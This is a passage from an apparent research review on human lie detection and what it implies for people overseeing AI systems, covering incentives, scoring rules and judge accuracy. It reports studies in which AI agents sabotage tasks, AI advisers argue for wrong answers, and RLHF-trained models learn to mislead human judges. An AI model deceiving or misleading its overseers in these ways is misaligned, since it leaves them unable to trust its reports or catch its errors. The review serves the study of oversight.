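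The limit of 0.36 also applies only to the cues that researchers measured, and it is an average. In a quarter of the groups, R_Dec was at least 0.65, which would allow about 80% accuracy. Judges can also miss useful evidence in a transcript. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, cite an earlier experiment with transcripts of interviews that included unexpected questions. Lay judges were right 54.7% of the time and experts 59.4%, but machine-learning models reached 69.4% with one set of text features and 77.3% with another.

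### Why people start by believing

Weak cues explain why people have trouble telling lies from truths, but not why they lean towards believing the sender. The deception researcher Timothy Levine addresses this tendency in his truth-default theory, published in 2014. He argues that people normally presume others are honest, often without considering the alternative. This presumption makes communication efficient and is usually right, because most communication is honest, but it leaves people vulnerable to an occasional lie.

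According to the theory, people abandon this presumption when something triggers suspicion. Loconte and colleagues list hidden goals, inconsistencies and third-party warnings as examples. Without such a trigger, people may not look for evidence of deception at all. This fits the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, in which few people given manipulative advice about purchases mentioned an ulterior motive.

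Ordinary deception experiments can't fully measure this effect, because they ask the judge whether each sender is lying. Bond and DePaulo found that judges called about 56% of messages truthful even with that prompt, and suggest that people are more trusting in everyday life. They also found that people were more likely to believe a sender they were talking to than one they only observed, which they attribute to people's reluctance to imply that the other person is a liar.

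This reluctance may persist when a warning comes from a machine. Loconte and colleagues showed 373 crowd workers ten written accounts each, some of them deceptive, with verdicts from a supposed AI lie detector. The detector was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others. People relied more on the more accurate detector, but they moved further from a verdict the more confident it was, especially if it was an accusation. Their changes to the verdicts either worsened the detector's performance or had no effect.

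Loconte and colleagues suggest truth-default theory and the social cost of accusing someone as explanations, but they also found that overconfidence played a part, because participants tended to overestimate their own ability to spot lies. An overseer who receives an alarm about an AI system might be similarly overconfident. The social cost may be lower, since calling a program deceptive doesn't insult anyone, but the experiment didn't test this.

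### Professional lie-catchers

If the evidence is the main problem, experience with liars should not help professionals much when they have the same evidence as everyone else. Bond and DePaulo's collection included 2,842 people in occupations that supposedly make them good at detecting deception, such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists, job interviewers and auditors. Across 19 studies in which these experts and non-experts judged the same messages, non-experts did better by 0.025 standard deviations, a tiny difference that could easily be due to chance.

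Across the whole collection of studies, experts averaged 54.5% correct and non-experts 53.3%, but this small advantage largely disappeared when Bond and DePaulo adjusted for other differences between the studies. Experts called 52% of messages truthful, compared with 56% for non-experts, so professional experience may make people more suspicious without making them better at telling lies from truths. The evidence for greater suspicion is mixed, however, because experts and non-experts who judged the same messages did not differ reliably in how often they believed them.

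A few people could still be exceptional at detecting lies even though average accuracy is low. The psychologists Paul Ekman and Maureen O'Sullivan claimed to have found some, whom they called "wizards". Paul Ekman Group's *Wizards of Lie Detection* describes a test with video clips of ten people, half of whom were lying. Tens of thousands of people took it, including members of American law enforcement and national security agencies, and only about 5% did better than chance.

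Charles Bond and Ahmet Uysal replied in 2007 that chance could explain the apparent wizards. Someone who guesses on all ten clips has a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight right. If 10,000 people guessed, about 107 would get at least nine right, and about six of those would get at least eight right on a second ten-clip test. A few high scores are therefore weak evidence of exceptional ability, unless the same people keep doing well on new tests and there are more of them than luck would produce.

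Later attempts to find stable lie-detection ability have had mixed results. *The reliability of lie detection performance* (2009) tested university students twice, a week apart. Their accuracy was highly consistent when they watched children answer yes-or-no questions about a misdeed, but their scores on different sets of accounts by adults were not significantly correlated. Science News' *Deception Detection* describes a study in which 35 police officers took four tests based on interviews. They were right 70% of the time overall, but no officer was consistently good or bad. The psychologist Aldert Vrij attributes police officers' somewhat higher accuracy mainly to the kind of lies they hear in interrogations, where the speaker has more at stake.

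In *Deception Detection Expertise* (2008), Gary Bond (not the Charles Bond of the other studies) showed students and law enforcement personnel videos of paroled felons. Two correctional officers were more than 80% accurate in a first assessment made up of several tests. Several tests are better evidence than one ten-item test, so a few exceptional judges may exist. But an organisation would need extensive testing to find them, and it couldn't assume that a person who judges felons accurately would also judge an AI system accurately.

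### Letting the expert ask questions

Most of these tests had professionals judge people from short videos, without the chance to question them as they would on the job. Levine and his team argued that real interrogators draw out the truth with strategic questions, so they let an expert conduct the interviews (Jarrett, 2014, *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*).

In the first study in *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014), one expert interviewed 33 people and judged all of them correctly. The researchers then showed recordings of the interviews to 136 students, who were right 79.1% of the time. According to PsyBlog's *The Secret To Amazing Lie Detection Is Not Body Language*, the same paper also reports that active questioning detected 97.8% of liars.

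The students' result is more informative than the expert's. They had no professional experience, but did better than any of the 292 groups in Bond and DePaulo's collection. The expert's questions seem to have produced evidence that even untrained people could use, which in the lens model means that the expert raised R_Dec. The expert's own accuracy is less certain, since 33 correct verdicts out of 33 are compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 89%, and one person can't represent a profession.

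According to Levine (2014), in *Active Deception Detection*, successful questioners collect information against which they can check the sender's story, prompt behaviour that distinguishes liars from honest people, and encourage admissions. Simply talking to the sender or asking questions works about as badly as watching. In Bond and DePaulo's data, too, people who talked to the sender were no better at separating lies from truths than people who observed the same conversation.

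An experiment that Hartwig and Bond describe shows how a good question can create evidence of lying. The liars and truth-tellers had all touched a briefcase, but only the liars had stolen a wallet from it. When the interviewer began by revealing that their fingerprints were on the briefcase, both groups gave plausible explanations, such as having moved it while looking for something, and judges couldn't tell them apart. When the interviewer asked whether they had seen or touched a briefcase without mentioning the fingerprints, liars often denied having been near it, which contradicted the evidence. Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015), which summarises Levine's work, gives an accuracy of up to 77% for expert questioning and 85% for withholding evidence in this way.

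### Better information and better use of it

Judges can also do well without asking questions if they know why the speaker might lie. In *Overlooking the Obvious*, Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013) asked 32 students to describe their favourite or least favourite high-school course. Each student could claim to like or dislike the course, but one claim let them leave at once and the other meant staying to watch a clock for another 15 minutes. All 32 made the claim that let them leave, which was a lie for half of them.

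Other students then judged whether each speaker lied. Some saw the instructions that created the incentive, some saw the speaker, and some saw both.

| What the judges saw | Correct |
|---|---|
| Instructions, then the speaker with sound | 99.1% |
| Instructions only | 97.3% and 97.4% in two experiments |
| Instructions, then the speaker without sound | 76.5% |
| Speaker with sound only | 58.4% |
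| Speaker without sound only | 50.6% |

Judges who saw only the instructions were almost always right. Adding a silent video of the speaker lowered accuracy by about 21 percentage points. The judges apparently stopped relying on the instructions, an almost perfect cue, because they thought they could see something in the speaker's face or movements. They did not have this problem when the video had sound, perhaps because they could compare the speaker's claim with the instructions, which revealed whether the course was a favourite.

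The 97% figure depends on an incentive that worked on everyone, which Bond and colleagues acknowledge is probably uncommon outside the laboratory. They give the example of a man on trial for murder. He has an equally strong motive to deny the crime whether he is guilty or innocent, so knowing his motive doesn't reveal whether his denial is true.

*The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tests whether people detect lies better when they rely on a single cue. In nine studies, people judged true and false accounts of recent activities, such as a walk around a university campus. Some judged honesty however they liked. Others judged only how detailed the account was or, in some studies, how easily someone could verify the details. In two combined studies of crowd workers, the researchers averaged the ratings of each account and used them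 to classify it as true or false. Unguided honesty ratings classified 50–52% of accounts correctly, despite financial incentives for accuracy, while ratings of detail classified 65–67% correctly.

In a small test of live interviews, four interviewers rated 44 people's accounts from 0 to 10 for detail and judged an account true if it scored at least six. They were right about 91% of the truths and 67% of the lies, or 79% overall. Using more cues did not help. In the largest study, with 405 participants, people who used only detail were right 66.4% of the time, compared with 59.1% for those who also considered three other cues. But the choice of cue matters, because ratings of how much people looked away barely differed between liars and truth-tellers.

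This result can be reconciled with Hartwig and Bond's conclusion that people already use roughly the right cues if unguided judges notice detail but also rely on many impressions that carry little information. Verschuere and colleagues also used material in which detail was an unusually good cue. In one set of interviews, trained coders counted an average of 38 details in the true accounts and 26 in the false ones. The researchers had told the liars to lie, and they warn that liars with more at stake might add details to seem credible. A simple rule can therefore help judges use evidence they would otherwise waste, but only while the cue remains valid.

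### What changes when the sender is an AI

A chatbot's lack of a face or voice matters less than it might seem. Bond and DePaulo found no significant difference in accuracy between judges who read transcripts and judges who saw and heard the sender. Judges who watched silent video did worse than those who read transcripts. Not seeing the sender may even help if it stops people from searching faces for signs that aren't there.

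The larger problem is that cues useful for judging human language may not work for AI. Hartwig and Bond suggest that liars sound vague or half-hearted partly because they are unfamiliar with what they describe and less emotionally invested in it. A language model can write a detailed, confident account of an invented event as easily as of a real one, so judging AI output by its level of detail could be useless or misleading. Consistent with this, Jones and colleagues found that when people were initially unsure of an answer, the AI's true arguments were hardly more persuasive than its false ones.

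Truth-default theory probably applies to many people who use AI systems for everyday tasks and have no particular reason to be suspicious. An overseer told to look for deception has such a reason, but long experience with an honest system could still restore the presumption of honesty. Bond and DePaulo's evidence on familiarity is mixed. In experiments that compared judges who had already seen a sender with judges who had not, the first group was right 55.9% of the time and the second 52.3%. Across the wider collection, however, judges were somewhat more likely to believe senders they had seen before.

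Incentives may be easier to discover for some AI systems than for people. If a company has instructed its customer-service agent to avoid paying refunds, an overseer who can read those instructions knows when to be suspicious. A goal that a system acquired in training is harder to discover. A system whose goal is to get its work approved has the same reason to call the work safe whether or not it is, just as a murder defendant has the same reason to claim innocence whether or not he is guilty.

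An AI system can also answer far more questions than a human suspect would tolerate. An overseer can put the same question to several fresh copies of the system, none with access to the others' answers, or, as Ren and colleagues did, compare its neutral answers with those it gives under pressure. But the visitors to the RogueAI game did little better than chance even though they could question the chatbots, which fits Levine's finding that merely asking questions doesn't help. Methods that make lying mentally tiring, such as asking a suspect to tell a story backwards, may not work on a machine.

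Withholding evidence seems more promising. An overseer could ask an agent which files it changed before showing it the log of its actions. If the log contradicted the agent's answer, the answer would be false, though it could still be an honest error. The overseer would also need a log that the agent could not alter.

Records also help people discover human lies. Bond and DePaulo cite research in which people described how they had discovered real lies. They rarely mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time. More often they had found physical evidence or heard from someone else, sometimes weeks or months later. An AI agent that edits files and sends e-mails can leave this kind of evidence from the start, but it helps only if someone recognises it. In the SHADE-Arena transcripts used by Xu and colleagues, judges could read what the agent had done, but their majority verdicts were wrong more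 often than right.

Applying the research on human lie-catchers directly to AI oversight is therefore risky. A police officer and a student judge a short video about equally badly because it contains little evidence of whether the speaker is lying. A log that shows a wrong payment or a hidden line of code can be nearly conclusive evidence, like the strong cue in the worked example, where a careful judge gained 18 percentage points over a careless one. With such evidence, effort and knowledge of the task could make much more difference than they have in a century of experiments on human liars.

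## Does paying or motivating judges make them more accurate?

Most research on human liars can't show whether incentives make judges more accurate, because few researchers have given judges a reason to try hard. In Bond and DePaulo's collection of studies, barely 12% of the 384 groups of judges had any special incentive to succeed. Bond and DePaulo recorded which groups had incentives but don't report those groups' accuracy, and their results on motivation concern only the people being judged. Their average of 54% correct therefore comes mostly from judges who gained nothing by being right. Judges of AI systems have usually been in the same position, so a critic could argue that judges in both kinds of study did poorly because they had little reason to try, not because they were unable to detect deception.

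Experiments that offer a reward to only some judges can test this objection. They suggest that pay can improve accuracy when people can check something, but rarely helps them judge honesty from a stranger's behaviour.

### What extra effort can buy

A reward may make a judge work harder, but hard work only helps if there is something to find and the judge can recognise it. Suppose a judge properly inspects a share e of the items and assumes that the rest are honest. If a proper inspection exposes a deception with probability q, the hit rate is

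H = e × q

Pay mainly affects e, while q depends on the evidence and on what the judge knows. (This simple model leaves out false alarms, which extra effort could reduce or increase.)

Effort is the main limit on accuracy when a judge checks an AI agent's payments against the invoices. Anyone who compares the two figures will almost always see a mismatch, so q, the chance of catching a wrong payment once it is checked, might be 0.95. A bored judge who checks 40% of the payments would then catch 38% of the wrong ones. If a bonus persuades the judge to check 80%, that share doubles to 76%.

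Lack of evidence limits how accurately judges can spot liars in silent ten-second videos of strangers. If careful viewing exposes only one lie in twenty, the same increase in effort raises the hit rate from 2% to 4%. Lack of knowledge has the same effect, so a judge who can't read code gains little by examining a sabotaged program for longer.

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 experiments and found that paying people for performance most often did not change their average performance. Pay did help in many judgement tasks where more effort leads to better answers. They liken effort to labour and knowledge to capital, so extra effort may achieve little without the right knowledge.

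Experimental rewards are usually small, and larger ones might work better. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 college students in Nairobi, offering rewards that reached more than a month's income. The students worked on problems that produce four well-known reasoning errors, including base-rate neglect, which is giving too little weight to how common something is when interpreting evidence about it. The largest rewards made students spend about 40% longer on the problems, but their performance improved only slightly or not at all, so lack of effort can't explain most of their errors. An overseer who neglects base rates could misread an alarm by giving too little weight to how rarely the system deceives anyone.

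### Motivated judges of human liars

In one of the few experiments that varied judges' motivation to detect lies, the more motivated judges were less accurate. For *Genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration … or is it?*, Porter, McCabe and colleagues (2007) showed 151 students videos of 12 people describing personal experiences, half of them invented. The highly motivated students were right 46.0% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the others, but were more confident.

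The highly motivated students had a relatively low hit rate and a high false-alarm rate, which reflects lower sensitivity, not just a change in how suspicious they were. If neither group leaned towards one answer, the accuracy figures correspond to a d′ of about 0.5 for the less motivated students and −0.2 for the highly motivated ones. The negative value means that the highly motivated students were wrong slightly more often than they were right.

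Porter and colleagues suggest that the motivated students had tunnel vision, forming an impression quickly and sticking to it. Michael Woodworth, one of the researchers, explains in Dalhousie University's *Detecting deception* (2007) that overconfident students spent less time reflecting on their decisions. Even inaccurate feedback reduced the harm from high motivation. Since false feedback can't teach anyone what lies look like, it probably helped by making students reconsider. If so, trying to motivate the students may have made them think less carefully about each video.

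The experiment doesn't show that money was responsible because, according to Dalhousie University, the researchers offered some students a financial reward and also told them that only a few people are particularly skilled at catching liars. The chance to prove themselves exceptional may have mattered more than the payment. The results for both groups are also unusual, since most groups in Bond and DePaulo's collection averaged between 50% and 60%. A repeat would probably find a smaller difference.

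*Motivation and interpersonal sensitivity* (Hall, Blanch and colleagues, 2009) describes a similar result from an earlier experiment by Forrest and Feldman (2000), in which people judged lies less accurately when the task seemed to reflect on their own ability. Forrest and Feldman thought that motivated judges paid too much attention to the speaker's words and too little to more revealing nonverbal signs. That is hard to reconcile with Bond and DePaulo's data, in which people who read transcripts did better than those who watched silent video. But both experiments suggest that personal pressure can make judges use the evidence badly, which would lower q in the model.

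Hall and colleagues ran 11 experiments on 1,369 students, mostly testing how well people read others rather than how well they detect lies. In five of the experiments, some students could win a cash prize of $15 to $100 for a high score. The tasks included recognising emotions from a face or voice and judging which of two people had higher status. The average effect of money on accuracy across the five experiments was zero to two decimal places. On a 15-question test that included some questions about deception, students who could win a prize averaged 9.63 correct answers, compared with 9.75 for those who could not.

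In four experiments, Hall and colleagues motivated students by either warning them about a memory test or urging them to remember as much as possible. This improved the students' recall of spoken words by 0.32 standard deviations but had no clear effect on their recall of gestures and expressions. The researchers suggest that people are used to concentrating on words but process nonverbal behaviour more automatically, so thinking about it may only distract them.

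None of those four experiments used money, so they don't show that a bonus would have the same effect. Hall and colleagues cite an experiment by Klein and Hodges in which payment improved people's guesses about what another person was thinking. People rely mostly on words in that task, which fits the idea that pay helps when closer attention reveals more evidence.

### When paid judges still miss the evidence

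Judges can perform poorly even when they have a financial reason to be accurate and the evidence would support better decisions. *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) used clips from *Golden Balls*, a British television show that ends with two contestants talking briefly and then each secretly choosing to split or steal the prize. The average prize was over £13,000. Contestants almost always said they would split, but 46% chose to steal.

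Serra-Garcia and Gneezy asked 615 people to watch 20 clips each and estimate how likely a contestant was to steal. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning a $5 bonus. The judges predicted the contestant's choice correctly 53.5% of the time, about as well as the mostly unpaid judges in Bond and DePaulo's collection. This comparison can't isolate the bonus's effect, because every judge could earn it and the clips differed from those in other studies.

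A machine-learning model correctly predicted the choices of 65.6% of contestants it had not seen before, using facial expressions, speech and facts such as the contestant's age and the size of the prize. More accurate predictions were therefore possible than people made, even when they could earn a bonus. Telling judges the contestant's choice after each prediction didn't improve their accuracy, and neither did running the experiment in a laboratory, where researchers could monitor them more closely.

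Better information helped more. In a second experiment, 597 judges again had a chance of a $5 bonus. One group saw no flags. For the other two, the researchers flagged four of the 20 clips with the model's prediction that the contestant was very likely or very unlikely to steal. One of these groups saw the flags before watching the clips and the other saw them afterwards. On the clips that could carry a "very likely to steal" flag, judges were right 40.7% of the time without flags, 46.9% when they saw the flag after the clip, and 60.9% when they saw it before. The difference between the first two figures could be due to chance.

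The two groups with flags had the same financial reward and spent about the same time on each clip (38.2 seconds for the flags-after group and 36.5 for the flags-before group), so the difference between them came from when they saw the flags, not from pay or effort. People who had already formed an opinion tended to stick to it. Across all 20 clips, judges who saw the flags first were right 59.2% of the time, compared with 54.4% for judges with no flags. Part of that gain was probably luck, because the flags-first judges also did about three percentage points better on clips without flags.

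### Deepfakes

Research on deepfakes, which are realistic videos altered with AI, includes a direct test of pay, though spotting a deepfake differs from judging whether an AI system is deceiving its user. In *Fooled twice*, Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra (2021) asked 210 crowd workers to classify 16 short videos as real or fake. The workers knew that each video had a 50% chance of being fake. One group could earn a £3 bonus for classifying a randomly selected video correctly, another read a warning about the dangers of deepfakes, and a control group received neither.

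On average, the group with the bonus classified 9.24 videos correctly, the group with the warning 9.34 and the control group 9.11. The bonus didn't change response bias either. Workers who could earn it called 10.88 videos real, compared with 11.00 in the control group, although only eight were real. A benefit of more than about five percentage points is unlikely given how much individual scores varied, but the experiment can't rule out a smaller one.

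Köbis and colleagues conclude that people lacked the ability, rather than the motivation, to spot deepfakes. They also acknowledge that the bonus may have had little room to increase motivation. In each of the three groups, more than three-quarters of participants rated their motivation at six or seven out of seven. Participants also answered 94.2% of the questions about the videos' content correctly, so most were paying attention, and e in the model was already high.

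Crowd workers on a flat fee may therefore be trying nearly as hard as they would for a modest bonus. If that is true of the workers who judge AI systems, their low pay is a less serious problem for those studies than it seems. But watching a ten-second video takes much less effort than reading a long record of an agent's work, and people who watch the video carefully might still skim the record.

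### News and scientific claims

Pay has had clearer effects on judgements about news. Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, asked 462 American adults whether 16 political headlines were accurate, and offered half of them up to $1 for correct answers. Those offered money averaged 11.01 correct answers and the rest averaged 10.43, a difference of less than four percentage points.

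The gain came mainly from true headlines that favoured the opposing party. People offered the reward rated 51.5% of these as accurate, compared with 38.3% among people not offered it. The reward had no clear effect on how people judged false headlines. It therefore reduced false alarms (true headlines rejected) without clearly improving the hit rate (false headlines rejected).

One possible explanation is that some people knew, or could have worked out, that the headlines were true but preferred not to say so. Another is that the reward led them to guess what a fact-checker would say. In a later experiment with 983 people, Rathje and colleagues tested a short text about the value of accuracy, with a promise of feedback but no money. It raised the share of true opposing-party headlines that people accepted from 35.2% to 44.0%, compared with 49.2% for a financial reward. Since the text had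 an effect without paying people to match anyone's answers, guessing what fact-checkers would say probably explains only part of the reward's effect.

Another of their experiments shows how a second incentive can interfere with a reward for accuracy. Some participants could earn money both for accuracy and for identifying headlines that their own party would like. Compared with participants who could earn neither reward, they had no statistically significant advantage in telling true headlines from false ones. A bonus for accuracy may do little to make an overseer more accurate if the overseer has other reasons to approve an AI system's work.

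In *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) used unfamiliar claims because people may recognise headlines that have already circulated. They summarised 20 politically sensitive findings from academic journals and reversed half of them to make them false. In one experiment, participants in the incentive group gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each mistake. In another, the amount was $1.50. Control groups received a flat fee.

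The table averages the results for claims that suited participants' politics and claims that did not, giving each type equal weight. In the d′ calculation, a hit is calling a false claim false, and a false alarm is calling a true claim false.

| Experiment | Group | True claims judged true | False claims judged false | Correct overall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents per claim | Flat fee | 54.1% | 60.9% | 57.5% | 0.38 |
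| 10 cents per claim | Paid for accuracy | 56.2% | 66.5% | 61.3% | 0.58 |
| $1.50 per claim | Flat fee | 48.1% | 64.4% | 56.2% | 0.32 |
| $1.50 per claim | Paid for accuracy | 51.5% | 66.4% | 58.9% | 0.46 |

In experiments by Stein and colleagues, paying people for accuracy improved their ability to separate true claims from false ones by only about three or four percentage points. A reward 15 times larger didn't produce a larger gain, though the comparison is imperfect because the two experiments used different crowdsourcing platforms. People also judged claims that suited their politics differently from claims that didn't, and across all three experiments, 66% to 78% of that gap remained when money was at stake. Stein and colleagues conclude that people mostly believed their wrong answers, which would explain why encouraging them to say what they knew helped so little.

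Looking for more evidence can supply that knowledge. In *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2022) showed 5,387 people posts about science in a simulated social media environment. The researchers tested a financial reward for accuracy and a pop-up that recommended professional fact-checkers' methods, such as checking what other websites say. Both encouraged people to check the posts, and the reward improved accuracy overall. Combining the two worked better than either alone. The model predicts this pattern when pay leads people to check and checking can reveal the answer.

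These experiments tested whether people could recognise false claims, so they are most relevant to AI systems that make false claims an overseer can look up.

### Paid people and misleading AI

A financial reward doesn't reliably protect people from bad AI advice. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, paid participants to spot human liars in transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, an American television show from the 1950s. In each episode, three contestants claimed to be the same person, and only one was telling the truth. Participants did slightly better than the 33% expected from guessing. They could then keep their answer or switch to an AI adviser's.

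Some participants had an adviser that was right about only one transcript in five. When they didn't know how poor it was, its advice made them significantly less accurate than they had been alone. Participants who learned the adviser's accuracy relied on it less and avoided this loss. This adviser was unreliable rather than deceptive, but Jones and colleagues found a similar result with an adviser that always argued for wrong answers. In both studies, people needed information about the adviser's record to protect themselves. In the study that offered a reward, the prospect of earning it did not make up for lacking that information.

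*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest experiment to a test of paid judges against a deceptive AI. Participants earned money for correct answers in an online quiz while either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them of a particular answer. When Claude argued for wrong answers, participants became less accurate and earned less. Claude was also more persuasive than the human persuaders, who also had a financial incentive.

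The chance to earn money was therefore not enough to stop people from believing a deceptive AI, but it may still have helped. All the quiz takers could earn money for being right, so we can't tell from the experiment how often they would have followed Claude without that incentive. Jones and colleagues offered no reward for accuracy, but they used different AI models, questions and participants, so comparing the two studies wouldn't isolate the effect of pay. The quiz takers also had to choose answers rather than say whether Claude was deceiving them.

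No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned judges to different levels of pay and measured how well they detect deception by an AI system. Existing evidence suggests that the effect of pay will depend on the type of deception. A bonus might persuade crowd workers like those in Xu and colleagues' study to compare each of an agent's actions with its instructions, which could make them much more accurate. But a bonus might only make them read for longer if they were looking for sabotage in code they don't understand. The largest rewards similarly made the students in Nairobi spend more time on problems without solving many more of them.

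## How does the form of payment change what judges do?

A payment rule can change judges' answers without changing how well they understand the evidence. A judge who earns a dollar for every correct verdict does best by giving whichever answer seems more likely. If the judge instead loses ten dollars for each missed deception, they should also flag many transcripts that are probably honest. Researchers who overlook this could mistake a sensible response to the payment for unusual trust or suspicion.

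Many researchers choose a payment without giving a reason. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowd workers made decisions with help from an AI system. Of these, 83 described base pay and 52 described a bonus, mostly with amounts set by rule of thumb. Only 12 discussed how incentives might have affected the results.

### Common forms of payment

Flat pay doesn't depend on the judge's answers, so it gives no financial reason to favour "honest" or "deceptive", but also little reason to read carefully. A bonus for correct answers gives judges more reason to be careful. Researchers can pay it for each correct answer or only above a cut-off. One study in the review paid $5 to anyone with more than 65% accuracy. A cut-off does little to motivate people who are sure they will reach it or sure they won't.

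Another study in the review penalized errors, adding 5 cents for a right answer and deducting 2 cents for a wrong one. Researchers can also set a larger penalty for one kind of error, to imitate a job in which missing sabotage is worse than raising a false alarm. Or they can ask judges how sure they are and base the payment on both their confidence and the correct answer.

### When to answer "deceptive"

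Suppose a judge thinks an item is deceptive with probability p. Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss, and suppose correct verdicts cost nothing. Answering "deceptive" has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA, because it is a mistake only if the item is honest. Answering "honest" has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The judge should therefore answer "deceptive" when

(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_miss

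which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a miss and a false alarm carry equal losses, the threshold for flagging an item is a 1/2 chance of deception. If a miss carries ten times the loss of a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. A judge who thinks there is a 20% chance of deception should then flag the item, since flagging has an expected loss of 0.8 and passing has an expected loss of 2, counting a false alarm as a loss of 1.

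Missing out on a bonus is also a loss, so paying the same amount for every correct answer sets the threshold at 1/2. Köbis and colleagues did this with a £3 bonus for spotting deepfakes, and Stein and colleagues did it with equal gains and losses for judging scientific claims. We can learn little from the response bias in such experiments about overseers for whom a miss is worse than a false alarm.

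The table shows what the rule implies for judges who know the base rate and have a d′ of 2. That d′ is much higher than people usually achieve with human liars, but it makes the pattern easy to see.

| Share of items that are deceptive | Cost of a miss | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Same as a false alarm | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| 50% | Ten times a false alarm | 98% | 56% | 71% |
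| 5% | Same as a false alarm | 32% | 1% | 96% |
| 5% | Ten times a false alarm | 75% | 9% | 90% |

When deception is rare, a bonus for each correct answer gives judges a reason to leave most of it unflagged. The judges in the third row are right 96% of the time but miss two-thirds of the deceptions. Raising the penalty for missing a deception more than doubles the share they catch and lowers their overall accuracy, but doesn't change their ability to tell deception from honesty (d′).

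Real judges won't follow the rule exactly. They may misjudge the base rate, and factors other than the payment may affect their decisions, such as the discomfort of making an accusation.

### Paying people to check

The threshold rule takes the judge's probability as given, but a good estimate takes work. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, include the cost of that work in a model of people who can either accept an AI's answer or solve the problem themselves. A right answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and solving the problem takes effort worth λ. Someone who wants to maximise their earnings, minus effort, accepts the AI's answer when

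P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

where P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right. If a right answer earns 6p, a wrong one costs nothing and the effort is worth 1p, the last term is 1/6. The person should accept the AI's answer even if their own would be up to 17 percentage points more likely to be right. With a penalty of 54p for errors, that gap shrinks to less than two points. Low stakes can therefore make careless reliance on an AI a rational choice, even for someone who knows exactly how reliable it is.

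To test whether a different payment would help, Holstein and colleagues gave 180 crowd workers five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images with an AI's advice. One group earned 6p for each correct answer. A second earned 3p, plus another 3p if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. A third earned 3p, plus 6p for solving an image correctly when the AI's confidence was low. The maximum earnings were the same in each group.

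People accepted the AI's answer without trying the problem 50.5% of the time in the first group, 13.0% in the second and 19.9% in the third. But their overall accuracy hardly differed, at 64.3%, 63.2% and 65.3%, though the third payment raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3% on images that people usually classify better than the AI.

The second payment failed partly because people gamed it. They chose to solve an image and then submitted the AI's answer anyway 45.4% of the time, compared with 17.3% in the first group. Some may have agreed with the AI, but others admitted that they only wanted the bonus. An overseer who earns extra for each independent check could likewise check carelessly and approve whatever the system proposed.

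### Paying for stated confidence

A yes-or-no verdict shows only whether a judge's probability is above or below the threshold. If judges report the probability itself, researchers can apply any threshold afterwards, including the 9% threshold for costly misses. This works only if judges report what they think. Whether they do depends on the scoring rule, the formula that sets their payment based on the reported probability and the truth.

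A scoring rule is proper if judges expect to earn most by reporting their true probability. The best-known example uses the Brier score, (r − o)², where r is the reported probability of deception and o is 1 if the item is deceptive and 0 if it is honest. Lower scores are better. For a judge whose true probability is p, the expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The judge can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when r equals p. A judge who thinks deception is 70% likely therefore expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

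Some payment rules that look fair are not proper. Suppose a judge earns $1 minus the distance between the report and the truth, so that reporting 70% earns 70 cents if the item is deceptive and 30 cents if it is honest. A judge who thinks the item is 70% likely to be deceptive expects 58 cents for reporting 70% but 70 cents for reporting 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

Even a proper scoring rule penalizes small exaggerations only slightly. A judge who believes 70% but reports 80% worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.01. Judges also have to understand that reporting their true estimates gives them the highest average earnings, and the calculation assumes that they care about those earnings, not about avoiding risk. One study in the review by Kaur and colleagues used the Brier score, explained to participants that it rewarded their true estimates, and tested whether they had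 understood.

### Persuasive wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues paid judges under a rule that was not proper. Their influential experiment tested whether training a model to win human approval makes its mistakes harder to catch. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a second model to predict which answers people will approve of, then train the main model to give answers that the second model rates highly.

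For a reading task, the researchers hired 35 people through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. All were native English speakers, and most were teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes to read a model's argument for one of two answers to a question about a long passage and decide which answer was right. For a programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

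These judges were more carefully selected than most. The researchers first hired 45 readers and 20 programmers, watched each evaluate ten practice items, and removed those who were careless, agreed blindly with the model or appeared to use ChatGPT.

The training made the models' outputs more convincing but barely more correct. The table shows judges' results before and after training. False approvals are the share of wrong outputs that judges accepted as correct, counting only questions that the model got wrong both times.

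| Task | False approvals before | False approvals after | All verdicts wrong before | All verdicts wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

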